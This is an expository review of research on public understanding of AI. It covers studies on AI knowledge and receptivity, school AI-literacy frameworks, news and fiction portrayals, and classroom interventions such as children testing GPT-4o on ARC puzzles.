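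Tully and colleagues asked people about their past use of AI products only in Study 3 of their seven studies. They averaged the answers for image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) found the same negative link for this average using several statistical methods, then analysed writing assistants separately from the other four tools.

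For the other four tools, the estimated probability that a person had never used a given one rose from 50 per cent for people two standard deviations below the average knowledge score to 82 per cent for people two standard deviations above it. For writing assistants it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .387). Most of the negative link therefore came from people with low scores being more likely to have tried less common products, which needn't mean that they used AI intensively.

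The result for writing assistants depends on what the analysis adjusts for. The figures above adjust for age, income, sex, general knowledge and desire for independence. When Inouzhe Valdes instead used the original adjustments, which leave out age and income but include enthusiasm for technology, people with lower scores did use writing assistants more often (p = .010). People who know more about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about technology, and enthusiastic people use AI more. Adjusting for enthusiasm therefore removes one reason why informed people might use AI more. It makes more sense not to adjust for it when the question is whether informed people in fact use AI more or less.

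Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and average 3 on a five-point scale of use. For each of the four less common tools, at least 65 per cent of participants answered "never", which counts as 1, so a random clicker would look like a keen user. They would stand out less on writing assistants, which about two-thirds of participants had used. But Tully and colleagues screened participants with an attention check and took into account their scores on a general-knowledge test, which random clicking should also have lowered. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link.

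The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Tully and colleagues' paper. People who score lower on tests about AI are somewhat more willing to give it tasks that seem to need human qualities, and they are more likely to say they have tried less common AI tools. But they are less willing to choose AI for machine-like tasks. Their general opinion of AI products hardly differs from that of higher scorers, and their use of chatbots may not differ either. The studies date from the early years of chatbots. If lower scorers are more willing to use AI because it seems magical to them, the link should weaken as people get used to machines that write stories and plan dates.

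### Studies in which informed people were keener

*Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* reports that Al Omari and colleagues surveyed several Arab countries and found that people with more tested knowledge of AI were more willing to use medical AI. It also reports that Tan and colleagues found more support for autonomous vehicles among people who knew more about them. These results needn't contradict Study 7, because informed people preferred AI for tasks that involve sensing and calculation, and many people may think of driving a car or reading a scan that way.

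Technology students also seem keen to use AI. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science programmes at one American university. The students rated their concern about twelve named risks of AI. They then read descriptions of ten AI applications that named no risks, and rated how risky each application was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

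Students rated the named risks 3.70 out of 5 on average and the applications 2.98. Privacy and data security scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored 3.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the risks in the abstract and underrate them in practice. The ratings don't establish this, because the two sets of questions cover different things. A student can worry about AI's effect on social inequality and reasonably see little danger in a learning program that adapts to each pupil.

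The computing and data students were more concerned about the risks named in the survey than students from other fields, and also more willing to adopt the applications. The groups didn't differ reliably in how risky they rated the applications. This suggests that people can be concerned about AI in general and still be willing to use it, but the survey included only 23 students from other fields. It also didn't test knowledge, and people who already like technology are more likely to study computing.

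### Why self-ratings and tests can give opposite results

Much of the evidence that people who know more about AI view it more favourably relies on people rating their own knowledge. In representative German surveys, *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* found that people who said they knew more about AI had a more positive attitude. *Beyond the machine*, a paper on public trust, cites similar findings for trust and for support of AI in public services.

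Self-ratings of AI knowledge also measure confidence and familiarity. Someone who makes pictures with AI every week will probably feel well informed and want to keep using it, but may not know how the program works. People who tend to agree with any statement can also score higher on both self-rated knowledge and stated liking for AI. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of university students and found a correlation of about .50 between AI literacy and belief in one's own abilities. The correlation was stronger in studies that used the researchers' own self-rating scales than in those that used objective tests.

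Test scores have their own mixture of ingredients, including schooling and the care people take over the answers. Among the Taiwanese teachers whom Zhang and colleagues studied, scores and self-ratings were only weakly related, and in the German surveys the relation was moderate. Even a strong relation would leave room for opposite results. Suppose willingness to use AI correlates at .30 with self-rated knowledge and at −.30 with test scores. The highest correlation that the two knowledge measures could then have with each other is

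(.30 × −.30) + √(1 − .30²) × √(1 − .30²) = −.09 + .91 = .82

Two measures of "AI literacy" can therefore correlate fairly well even when one is linked to greater willingness to use AI and the other to less. A headline that people with high AI literacy like AI more, or less, means little unless readers know how the researchers measured literacy.

### Why these links don't predict what a lesson would do

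Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal. They acknowledge, however, that their studies measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of teaching them. People's attitudes to AI could therefore affect how much they learn about it, or a third factor such as schooling could affect both. The evidence that people like AI because it seems magical has the same weakness, since people who enjoy using AI may come to describe it as magical.

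More elaborate statistics don't settle whether information changes people's views of AI or their views lead them to seek information. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, drew a network of links between the answers of 1,506 people in Germany, including how well informed they felt and whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity. Before the software searched for links, the researchers ruled out any arrow from people's views of AI to how informed they felt, so the network can't distinguish between the two explanations. A panel study, which follows the same people for months or years, could at least show which tends to change first.

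Even if knowledge caused all of the difference in Study 4, a lesson that gave people three more correct answers would lower their preference for AI by only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, the same gain would lower general receptivity by about 0.12 points. The effect would also depend on what the lesson taught, since learning that chatbots invent sources and learning that they can help find a disease both count as knowing more about AI. Only experiments can measure the effect of a lesson. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, trust in AI fell both among those who took the training and among those who didn't.

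## What school materials and news coverage say about AI

In April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, an American initiative of computer scientists and schoolteachers called AI4K12 released a poster called "Five Big Ideas in AI". The ideas are that computers perceive the world using sensors, that AI programs keep representations of the world and reason with them, that computers can learn from data, that programs need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people, and that AI can affect society for better or worse. The poster is available in 15 languages, according to Government Technology's *Advisory Group Promotes ‘5 Big Ideas in AI’ for K-12 Schools*. DeHoog and Zhu (2026) combined 24 reviews of AI education for children in *Learning AI Early* and concluded that the five ideas have become the main framework for deciding what young pupils should know.

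### What the frameworks cover

Four of AI4K12's five ideas are about how machines work, and none is about using AI well. The ideas also describe robots better than chatbots. A text chatbot has no sensors, so a pupil who applied the first idea to ChatGPT could come to believe what the Finnish children wrote, that AI gathers information through sensors.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a framework for students in 2024. The framework's four categories are a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Each has three levels, from understanding to creating.

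In June 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission presented a more detailed framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, with 19 competences in four groups. Pupils learn to engage with AI, for instance by deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what it produces. They also learn to create with it, to manage it by dividing work between people and machines, and to shape it by testing and designing simple systems. Each competence has classroom examples at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. In one, pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check the restaurants that an AI system recommends. In another, they search screenshots of chatbots for features that keep people using them, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

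In 2029, the OECD's PISA study of 15-year-olds will test media and AI literacy for the first time. PISA will run in more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian research council in charge of it. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. Its five competences are acting ethically and responsibly, accessing and using media, analysing and evaluating, taking part and collaborating, and creating. In the example task, students get instructions through a simulated chat program, read a news item in a simulated browser and search other pages to assess it.

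The table sorts the main headings of the four frameworks by subject. Some headings could go in more than one column.

| Framework | How AI works | Using and judging AI | Ethics and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4K12 (2019), 5 ideas | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| UNESCO for students (2024), 4 categories | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OECD and European Union (2026), 19 competences | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| PISA 2029 first draft, 5 competences | 0 | 4 | 1 |

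The newer frameworks devote more space to using AI, probably because children in 2019 had few AI programs they could direct themselves. Headings are only a rough guide to content. UNESCO's "techniques and applications" also includes practical use, and a teacher can spend a month on one heading and an hour on another.

The PISA draft leaves out how AI works, and this omission could matter most because governments pay attention to PISA scores. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues leave the more technical understanding of AI to the other OECD framework. Unless the final version changes this, a country's pupils could score well in "media and AI literacy" while believing, like many American adults, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

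### Large-scale risks

None of the 19 competences or 57 classroom examples in the OECD and European Union framework mentions people losing control of AI or AI causing a catastrophe. The closest is an exercise in which pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. The harms the framework covers include bias, false information, manipulation, loss of privacy, the copying of artists' work, and the use of energy and water. It doesn't mention job losses, although most American adults expect AI to cause them.

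The introduction to the PISA draft concentrates on online dangers such as misinformation, cyberbullying, identity theft and grooming. AI4K12's fifth idea is broad enough to include any harm to society, but teachers have to decide which harms to discuss.

Primary schools have good reasons to leave out human extinction, because young children can do little with the idea and experts disagree about how likely it is. These reasons are weaker for the oldest pupils, who in other exercises debate whether clearer climate forecasts are worth relying on a model that nobody can fully explain. Teenagers will also hear about extinction anyway, because it worries many adults. The framework gives them no practice in judging predictions of disaster, though it does have them check a restaurant tip.

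### What lessons contain

Frameworks show what their writers want schools to teach, which may differ from what teachers do. In *AI Literacy in K-12 System*, Lazzari and Alioto compared 12 reviews of AI teaching in schools, published between 2022 and 2024. They found that ethics is prominent in research on AI literacy, but lessons deal mainly with how AI works. DeHoog and Zhu also report that programmes often put technical skills before ethical and social questions.

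The agreement between the two reviews of reviews is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each relies on a single earlier review for this point. The field is small, so the earlier reviews probably also cover many of the same lessons. Most of those lessons come from research projects, so they may not be typical of ordinary classrooms.

In a common type of lesson for young children, pupils collect and label a small set of examples, train a model on them and look at its mistakes. Tools such as Google's Teachable Machine let them do this without programming. The exercise shows clearly how a model trained on unrepresentative pictures makes unfair or silly errors. It is less useful for explaining chatbots, because developers train those in several stages on vast amounts of text, and classifying pictures doesn't show pupils how a model predicts words.

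Gu and Ericson reviewed 124 publications on AI literacy and found that they hardly ever mention older approaches to AI such as knowledge representation and reasoning, the subject of the second of the five big ideas. In these publications, "AI" usually means machine learning or generative AI. Researchers who cite the five ideas as their framework may therefore teach only some of them.

The lesson pack Experience AI seems to have a different balance. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, the British charity that publishes it, compared the lessons with UNESCO's framework in *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO’s AI competency framework*. Most of the learning objectives belonged to the human-centred mindset category, and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other three. Most were at the lowest level, understanding, though many required pupils to apply what they had learned. However,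 the foundation judged its own material, and "human-centred mindset" is broad enough to fit many objectives, so an outside team using fixed rules might sort the same lessons differently.

### Descriptions of AI as a person

Some official guidance describes AI in the human-like terms that teachers are supposed to correct. In *The Language on GenAI*, Heinsfeld and Veletsianos (2025) examined UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education and research, which is separate from its framework for students. They found metaphors that gave AI biological traits, mental abilities and leadership qualities. In their view, such language makes AI more relatable but encourages too much optimism about it and dependence on it, partly because it presents AI as an essential partner in teaching.

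Heinsfeld and Veletsianos used critical discourse analysis, which interprets how a text's wording supports certain assumptions. The method can identify these metaphors in the guidance and support an argument about what they imply, but it doesn't show whether teachers who read the guidance came to think of AI as a colleague.

The OECD and European Union framework includes a basic exercise in which pupils hear phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", pick out the misleading ones and look for better descriptions. Yet it also calls AI a "creative partner" and lists collaboration with AI among the skills that pupils need. "Partner" may be harmless shorthand, but some of the chatbot users whom CNTI interviewed also used "thinks" as harmless shorthand, and the exercise treats that word as misleading.

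Avoiding human-like words can also introduce a different mistake. In the advanced version of this exercise, pupils explain how AI tools produce their output by "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities". Many adults already believe that AI follows rules that programmers wrote, and pupils could easily take "programmed processes" to mean that. The framework avoids this mistake in a lesson on sorting rubbish, where one child plays a robot that follows fixed rules and fails when an item doesn't fit them. The class then considers how a system could learn from examples instead.

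The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), contains the firmer claim that AI systems work without consciousness, understanding or intention. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and whether a system "understands" depends on what the word means. A teacher who presents all three denials as settled teaches pupils a philosophical position along with the technical explanation.

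### Limits that AI has already passed

The poster of the five big ideas contains the clearest example of outdated teaching. The version hosted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, states that today's AI systems "lack the general reasoning and conversational capabilities of even a child". This was reasonable in 2019, but chatbots now hold long conversations about almost any subject, so a pupil with a phone can quickly disprove it.

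Other parts of AI4K12's poster are less dated. In its passage on learning, *Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence* explains that people must usually supply the training data but that the machine sometimes acquires it itself. This helps answer whether AI can learn on its own, a question that divided the American science teachers in the 2021 survey.

Outdated claims about what AI cannot do can also appear in new documents. The OECD and European Union framework includes 17 statements of what pupils should know. One is that AI has no emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, grasp of context or originality, and only simulates them. The works cited for this statement date from 2016 to 2023.

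This is misleading as a description of what AI can do. The AlphaEvolve system, for example, improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems. If that counts as simulated originality, the statement doesn't help a pupil predict which tasks a system can handle. The policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science make a similar claim, that AI can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects to this claim and suggests asking which task it refers to and how reliably a given system performs that task.

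In a third example, a basic exercise from the same framework, pupils match AI with summarising and search engines with research. AI and search engines are no longer separate tools, since search engines now show AI summaries and many chatbots search the web.

Lessons in checking AI answers stay useful longer than lists of things AI can't do, because pupils have to unlearn a limit once a newer model overcomes it. In one advanced exercise, pupils compare several AI-generated accounts of a historical event with primary or secondary sources and argue for the account they would use. The exercise will still be worth doing when the accounts contain fewer mistakes, because it teaches pupils a way to find out how good a system is.

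### Who writes and pays for the materials

Public money paid for much of this work. AI4K12 received funding from the US National Science Foundation in March 2019. The European Commission co-funded the framework it published with the OECD. Most of the experts who advised on the framework came from universities, public bodies and educational organisations, though the computer maker Lenovo had a representative in the expert group until March 2025.

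Technology companies are also involved in school materials about AI. CodeAI, an American non-profit until recently called Code.org, managed the OECD and European Union project, including its research and drafting. Its major donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Raspberry Pi Foundation developed Experience AI with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and launched it in 2023. Companies can also influence materials through the evidence they supply. To show how common AI is among European teenagers, the framework cites a 2025 survey by Google and a partner, in which 96 per cent of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools at least a few times a week.

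Companies that sell AI benefit when schools teach children to use it, so materials they help fund could end up promoting their products. But public bodies can promote AI without any company's money. Heinsfeld and Veletsianos criticise UNESCO's guidance for promoting AI, saying it presents a narrow future for education with AI at its centre.

Rowe (2026) writes in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an article on the website of the OECD and European Union framework, that the framework encourages pupils to use AI but also teaches them when not to, and that refusing it can be a responsible choice. This emphasis grew after more than 2,000 people commented on the draft of May 2025. The number of competences also fell to 19, from 22 in the draft as described by Malta's digital authority, MDIA.

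The exercises partly support Rowe. In one, pupils argue over whether a task needs fixed rules, machine learning or no AI at all. Another, on streaks and flattering replies, teaches them to notice how companies hold their attention, so it does not read as advertising. But three of the four competences on creating have pupils use AI to develop their own ideas, and eight of the 19 competences overall are about using AI.

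The introduction leans further towards adoption. It links AI literacy to realising AI's full potential, and its list of obstacles to teaching AI literacy includes the need to deal with "fears or misconceptions" about AI. Treating fears and misconceptions together is a mistake, because a pupil who fears that AI will make it harder to find work may understand the technology well.

None of this shows that company funding changes what lessons contain. To test that, researchers would have to code company-funded and independent lessons by the same rules and count how often each group presents not using AI as an option.

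### Human-like language in research and the news

Journalists describe AI in human terms more than researchers do, and researchers have increasingly done so too. *AnthroScore*, a 2024 study by Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues that Lin cites, measured this automatically in 15 years of computer-science papers and in news headlines about such papers.

Their method starts by hiding the name of the system in a sentence. In "The model answered the question", the words "the model" disappear, and a language model estimates how likely a human pronoun such as "she" is in the gap compared with a non-human one such as "it". The score is the logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

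score = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

If the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.15, for example, the score would be log 2, or about 0.7. A positive score means the rest of the sentence fits a person better than a thing. The method doesn't rely on a list of forbidden words, so it can detect human-like descriptions that nobody thought to list.

Scores in research papers rose steadily and were highest in papers on language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they were about. Part of the rise may reflect changes in the systems. A program from 2008 might have classified emails, while a chatbot answers, explains and translates. These verbs usually have a human subject, but "the model translated the letter" is accurate. Some of the gap between papers and headlines may come from the format, because headlines are short and tend to have a subject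 that does something.

### The shift towards danger

News coverage of AI focused more on danger after the release of ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2025) analysed more than 5,800 English-language articles from heavily visited news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. They used software to sort sentences by the kind of situation described and AI's role in it, such as a source of danger, then read some of the material closely.

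The number of articles mentioning AI rose about tenfold. Coverage focused more on experts and political leaders, associated AI more closely with risks and gave it more human-like qualities. Lin cites Lee and Park's 2026 study of leading American news outlets as further evidence of this shift.

News coverage may have become more alarmist because of events rather than journalists' choices. In March 2023, within the period studied, well-known researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Accurate reports of the letter would have discussed danger. The study period ended about six months after ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show whether the emphasis on danger lasted.

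Public concern about AI also jumped in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that overlaps with the change in news coverage. A content analysis can't show whether the coverage caused the concern, because it only measures what articles contained. Many readers were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, and only experiments that vary the coverage people see can separate the effect of the news from the effect of using ChatGPT.

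People's own descriptions of AI don't simply follow the news either. Lin cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which the metaphors people used for AI suggested that they came to see it as warmer and more human-like. The news also came to portray AI as more human-like, but it ran more stories about danger too, which makes the increase in warmth hard to explain by news coverage. That increase may come from using chatbots, which companies train to be polite.

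### Whom journalists quote

Before ChatGPT, much of the news about AI came from companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

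Executives have issued some of the most widely reported warnings about AI, so company sources don't always make coverage favourable, but they can influence which subjects come up. A reporter who starts from a product launch will probably ask what the product does and when it goes on sale. The reporter has less reason to ask who labelled its training data, so readers are less likely to learn about that work. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that Americans often overlook problems that begin with developers' decisions about data.

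The British figures date from a time when few readers had used a chatbot and governments had hardly begun to regulate AI. News coverage paid more attention to political leaders in 2023, which suggests that companies' share of the debate may have fallen. However, experts who work for AI companies also count as industry sources, so coverage could rely more on experts without relying less on industry.

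### How many people read about AI in depth

Most people see AI mentioned in the news without reading much about it. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Pew Research Center, draws on about 2.5 million page visits made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The researchers searched the text of these pages for terms related to AI and trained a model to separate pages that only mentioned AI in passing from those that discussed it substantially.

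| At least once during the month | Percentage of adults |
|---|---|
| Visited any page that mentioned AI | 93 |
| Saw a search page with an AI-generated summary | 58 |
| Visited a news page that mentioned AI | 52 |
| Visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool | 13 |
| Searched for something about AI | 10 |
| Visited a news page that discussed AI in depth | 8 |

Many of the passing mentions were just a company's name in a stock market story or a headline at the side of the page. The in-depth group was also broad, and included a report on share prices that discussed Nvidia's chips and an article about a man who complained that a chatbot had falsely accused him of a serious crime. Fewer than 8 per cent would therefore have read an article about how AI works or what risks it poses.

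The true reach of in-depth coverage was higher than 8 per cent. The software recorded browsers but not apps, missed unregistered devices, and couldn't retrieve text behind a paywall or login. It also didn't record television, radio or conversation. These gaps can be large. The figure for chatbots, for example, excludes use of the ChatGPT app, which is common.

Even so, the result helps explain how people can hear a lot about AI and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers. Nearly half of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they had heard or read "a lot" about AI. A person can honestly say this after seeing AI in headlines, advertisements and search results every day, without having read one article that explains it.

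The browsing data also suggest that news coverage can explain only some of what people think about AI. If few people read long articles, few will see a careful account of AI risk in the tenth paragraph, and headlines matter more. In the AnthroScore study, headlines also used more human-like language than the research did. But the browsing data come from March 2025, an ordinary month, and many more people may have read about AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

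Researchers have studied news coverage of AI much less than opinions about it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes. Nearly 60 per cent used surveys, and only 3.2 per cent, or about eight, analysed news media. Because the review searched for work on attitudes, it will have missed some studies of journalism. Most of the evidence on coverage is also in English, so it is unclear what people elsewhere read about AI.

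### AI in fiction

Films and novels pay far more attention to AI turning against people than school frameworks do. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope to be free from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope to gain power over others through AI, but fear that it will rise up against them.

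Two of these fears, uselessness and uprising, resemble the job losses and loss of control that the OECD and European Union's classroom exercises leave out. Pupils who learn about these risks mainly from stories will get versions written to hold an audience. In a typical film, the machine hates its makers or wants to be free, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI usually describe a capable system pursuing a goal that its developers specified badly.

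Fiction also influences who seems to belong in the field. In *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) examined 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found that only about 8 per cent of the AI scientists and engineers in them were women.

Filmmakers also need something they can show on screen, so films about AI are usually about robots. Many of the Cypriot schoolchildren drew robots too.

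## What lessons about AI change in classroom studies

School lessons about AI produce large average gains on measures of AI literacy. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*, combined 57 effect sizes from 16 articles and found an average effect of g = 0.892. It is much less clear what the pupils learned, because the measures of AI literacy range from test scores to confidence ratings.

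### How large the average gain is

An effect of 0.892 means that about 81 per cent of the taught pupils scored higher than the average untaught pupil, if scores follow a bell curve and the figure compares pupils who had lessons with pupils who didn't. On a 20-question test with a standard deviation of 4, that would be between three and four extra right answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.548 to 1.236, or from about two extra right answers to about five.

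That interval is for the average effect, and results vary more from course to course. If the 16 articles counted equally, their results would need a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to produce an interval this wide. A course one standard deviation below the average would then have had a small effect, about 0.2. Some of this spread is chance variation in small classes, but a school that adopts a course can't count on the average gain.

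The meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that AI lessons have consistently positive effects across contexts. Sixteen articles are too few to support that conclusion. The results vary so much that a comparison of ten articles with six would need a gap of about 0.7 to reach significance. Primary pupils could have gained half as much as secondary pupils without the analysis detecting it.

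An earlier meta-analysis of 64 studies in Korean schools, from 2019 to 2023, found nearly the same average, 0.897, with a narrower interval of 0.781 to 1.013. The two averages are only partly comparable, because the Korean one covers much more than knowledge of AI. Many of the studies measured creative problem-solving or computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out. One measured primary pupils' sensitivity to the environment after lessons that applied AI to marine pollution.

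The Korean effects were large for cognitive outcomes and medium for feelings and attitudes, but these attitudes are not necessarily views of AI. Park and Kwon (2023), in *Implementing artificial intelligence education for middle school technology education*, developed a 16-hour Korean course and measured attitudes toward technology in general. A pupil could enjoy technology more after such a course and still worry about AI as much as before.

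Good tests of understanding are scarce. DeHoog and Zhu cite a review by Casal-Otero and colleagues, who noted that few studies systematically check whether young learners understand AI concepts. Jones reviewed 39 studies that measured university students' AI literacy and found that most relied on self-reports and few used objective tests.

### One-day workshops in Australia

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates workshops with pupils aged 12 to 17 at three government schools in New South Wales. Before the workshops, 74 per cent of them said they got information about AI from social media and 36 per cent from teachers.

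Day of AI Australia, a charity, ran the workshops in a single day. All pupils had lessons on how AI learns from data and on its ethics. Some then had lessons on safety, privacy and misinformation, and others had one on careers. The researchers analysed 205 questionnaires from before the lessons and 163 from the end of the day. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers could not match a pupil's two sets of answers because the questionnaires were anonymous.

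Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose most (r = .445, equivalent to a d of roughly 1.0). This effect is slightly larger than the average in the meta-analysis, but the questionnaire did not test whether pupils knew how AI works. Pupils also gave themselves higher ratings for understanding how developers train AI (r = .399) and why it can be biased or wrong (r = .302).

In the closest thing to a knowledge test, pupils picked the products they thought used AI from a list. The table shows the percentage who picked each product.

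| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Google | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| TikTok | 82.9 | 95.7 |
| Spotify | 60.5 | 76.7 |
| Face unlock | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Netflix | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Calculator | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Microwave | 10.2 | 11.0 |

The workshops seem to have corrected one misconception, that a recommendation "algorithm" isn't AI. Pupils weren't simply ticking more boxes by the end of the day, since the figures for calculators and microwaves hardly changed. But the workshops didn't correct the opposite mistake, as three in ten pupils still thought a calculator uses AI.

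Missing questionnaires make the smaller gains uncertain. The second set was 42 short, mostly because 35 pupils at one school didn't hand theirs in. If all 42 missing pupils had said that Netflix doesn't use AI, the share who said it does would still have risen, to 52 per cent. On the same extreme assumption, the gain for Spotify would have almost disappeared and the figure for TikTok would have fallen.

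Views of AI barely changed, and if concern changed at all, it became more specific. Pupils were no more or less keen on AI tools at school, and their expectations of AI's effect on society didn't shift reliably. Of five questions about these views, only the one about AI's impact on their future jobs passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only just (p = .049). With five questions, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one will pass by luck. Bergh and colleagues don't say whether the worry about jobs rose or fell. The importance pupils attached to consent over data changed more clearly, although the effect was small (r = .175).

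The survey also found that, before the lessons, 82 per cent of pupils had seen deepfakes, which are recordings or pictures made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they never did. Seven per cent said they had made one. Only 34 per cent were confident they would know what to do if someone made one of them. Bergh and colleagues give no later figures for this question, so it is unknown whether the safety lessons helped.

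Programme staff handed out and collected the questionnaires, which may have encouraged pupils to report that they had learned a lot. But some pupils criticised the programme in their written comments, asking for "more activities and less talking".

### A longer course that joins technical ideas and ethics

A one-day workshop leaves little time to connect how AI works with how it affects people. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have designed longer courses that teach both together. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) describes three of these courses, in which pupils made art, danced or trained robots with AI. In the summer of 2020, schoolteachers from across the United States helped teach them online to pupils from their own schools.

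Everyday AI's *DAILy Curriculum*, another MIT course, has 22 lessons for children aged about 10 to 14. Pupils train a model to make predictions, look for bias in it, make pictures with an image generator and discuss how AI relates to their own future. Teachers can spread the lessons across other subjects.

In an evaluation of a middle-school workshop with this mix of technical ideas, ethics and careers, most pupils gained a general understanding of AI, including supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The pupils could also identify bias and describe ways to reduce it. By the end, nearly half explained AI as something that affects their own lives, careers or society, and not just as a technical subject.

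Views of risk again changed mainly towards more specific concerns. A pupil who says a model treats people unfairly because its training examples were one-sided, and suggests collecting better ones, has a more useful concern than one who says AI is dangerous. Concern can also increase at the same time, as it did among the 31 middle-school pupils in the workshop Gu and Ericson describe.

More than half of the pupils still didn't mention any wider consequences when they explained AI. Those who did had just finished a course that covered such consequences, so they may partly have been recalling the lessons.

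### Children who watched AI fail at puzzles

Some lessons aim at a single misconception. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a game designed to show children that a confident answer from AI can be wrong. Errors in text are hard for children to notice because they may not know the subject and the answer looks tidy. The game therefore uses twelve coloured-grid puzzles that 106 American children had tried at a science event. A child who has solved one can quickly see whether AI got it right.

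Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 played the game at a summer camp, in two 90-minute sessions. In the first session, they solved puzzles, then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to solve the same ones and explain its answers. In the second, they typed hints to help the model.

The children began with high expectations of AI. One group was sure that it would solve a puzzle they had found easy, and a six-year-old explained that "AI kind of knows everything". The group burst out laughing when the AI failed. After more failures, another child predicted that AI might be faster than people but wrong.

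They also learned to compare an answer with its explanation. In one case GPT-4o described a teal frame around a white centre but also wrote that it had left the corners white. One boy accepted the explanation and blamed the drawing. A girl in his group noticed that a frame with white corners isn't a complete frame, so the explanation contradicted itself. Comparing the two is a useful habit with any chatbot, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation.

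Writing the hints was harder. One group began with "make a pattern of the colors and gray", then added that the colours should alternate, then that the background should be white, and finally listed every colour. GPT-4o came close but never got the pattern right, and one girl told it, "I am so done with you, AI."

Dangol and colleagues didn't test the children's knowledge before and after they played, so the evidence is what the children said during play. It suggests that watching the failures weakened the belief that AI knows everything. But some children replaced it with other doubtful beliefs. One group decided that AI has "the internet's mind" and only has the information it is given, which is close to the idea that it looks up its answers. A boy who kept pressing the button and got a different answer each time concluded that "AI is stupid" and only "gets lucky".

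The comparison between children and AI was also less equal than it seemed. The children saw coloured pictures, while the game's software converted each picture into rows of numbers for GPT-4o and converted its reply back into colours. A child who urged it to "think like a human being" couldn't know that it had received numbers instead of the picture. Several children became more confident that they could outdo AI, but the study didn't measure views of AI's wider risks and benefits.

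That confidence would not last through a session with a current model. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and Dangol and colleagues chose them partly because people did well on them and AI did badly. They noted that o3, a newer OpenAI model, was already better at them. AI has since made rapid progress on two harder successors. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

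ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in interactive environments without giving them the rules or the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test set-up. Three months later, Faisal reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with a special set-up. A leading model would very probably solve all twelve of the children's puzzles.

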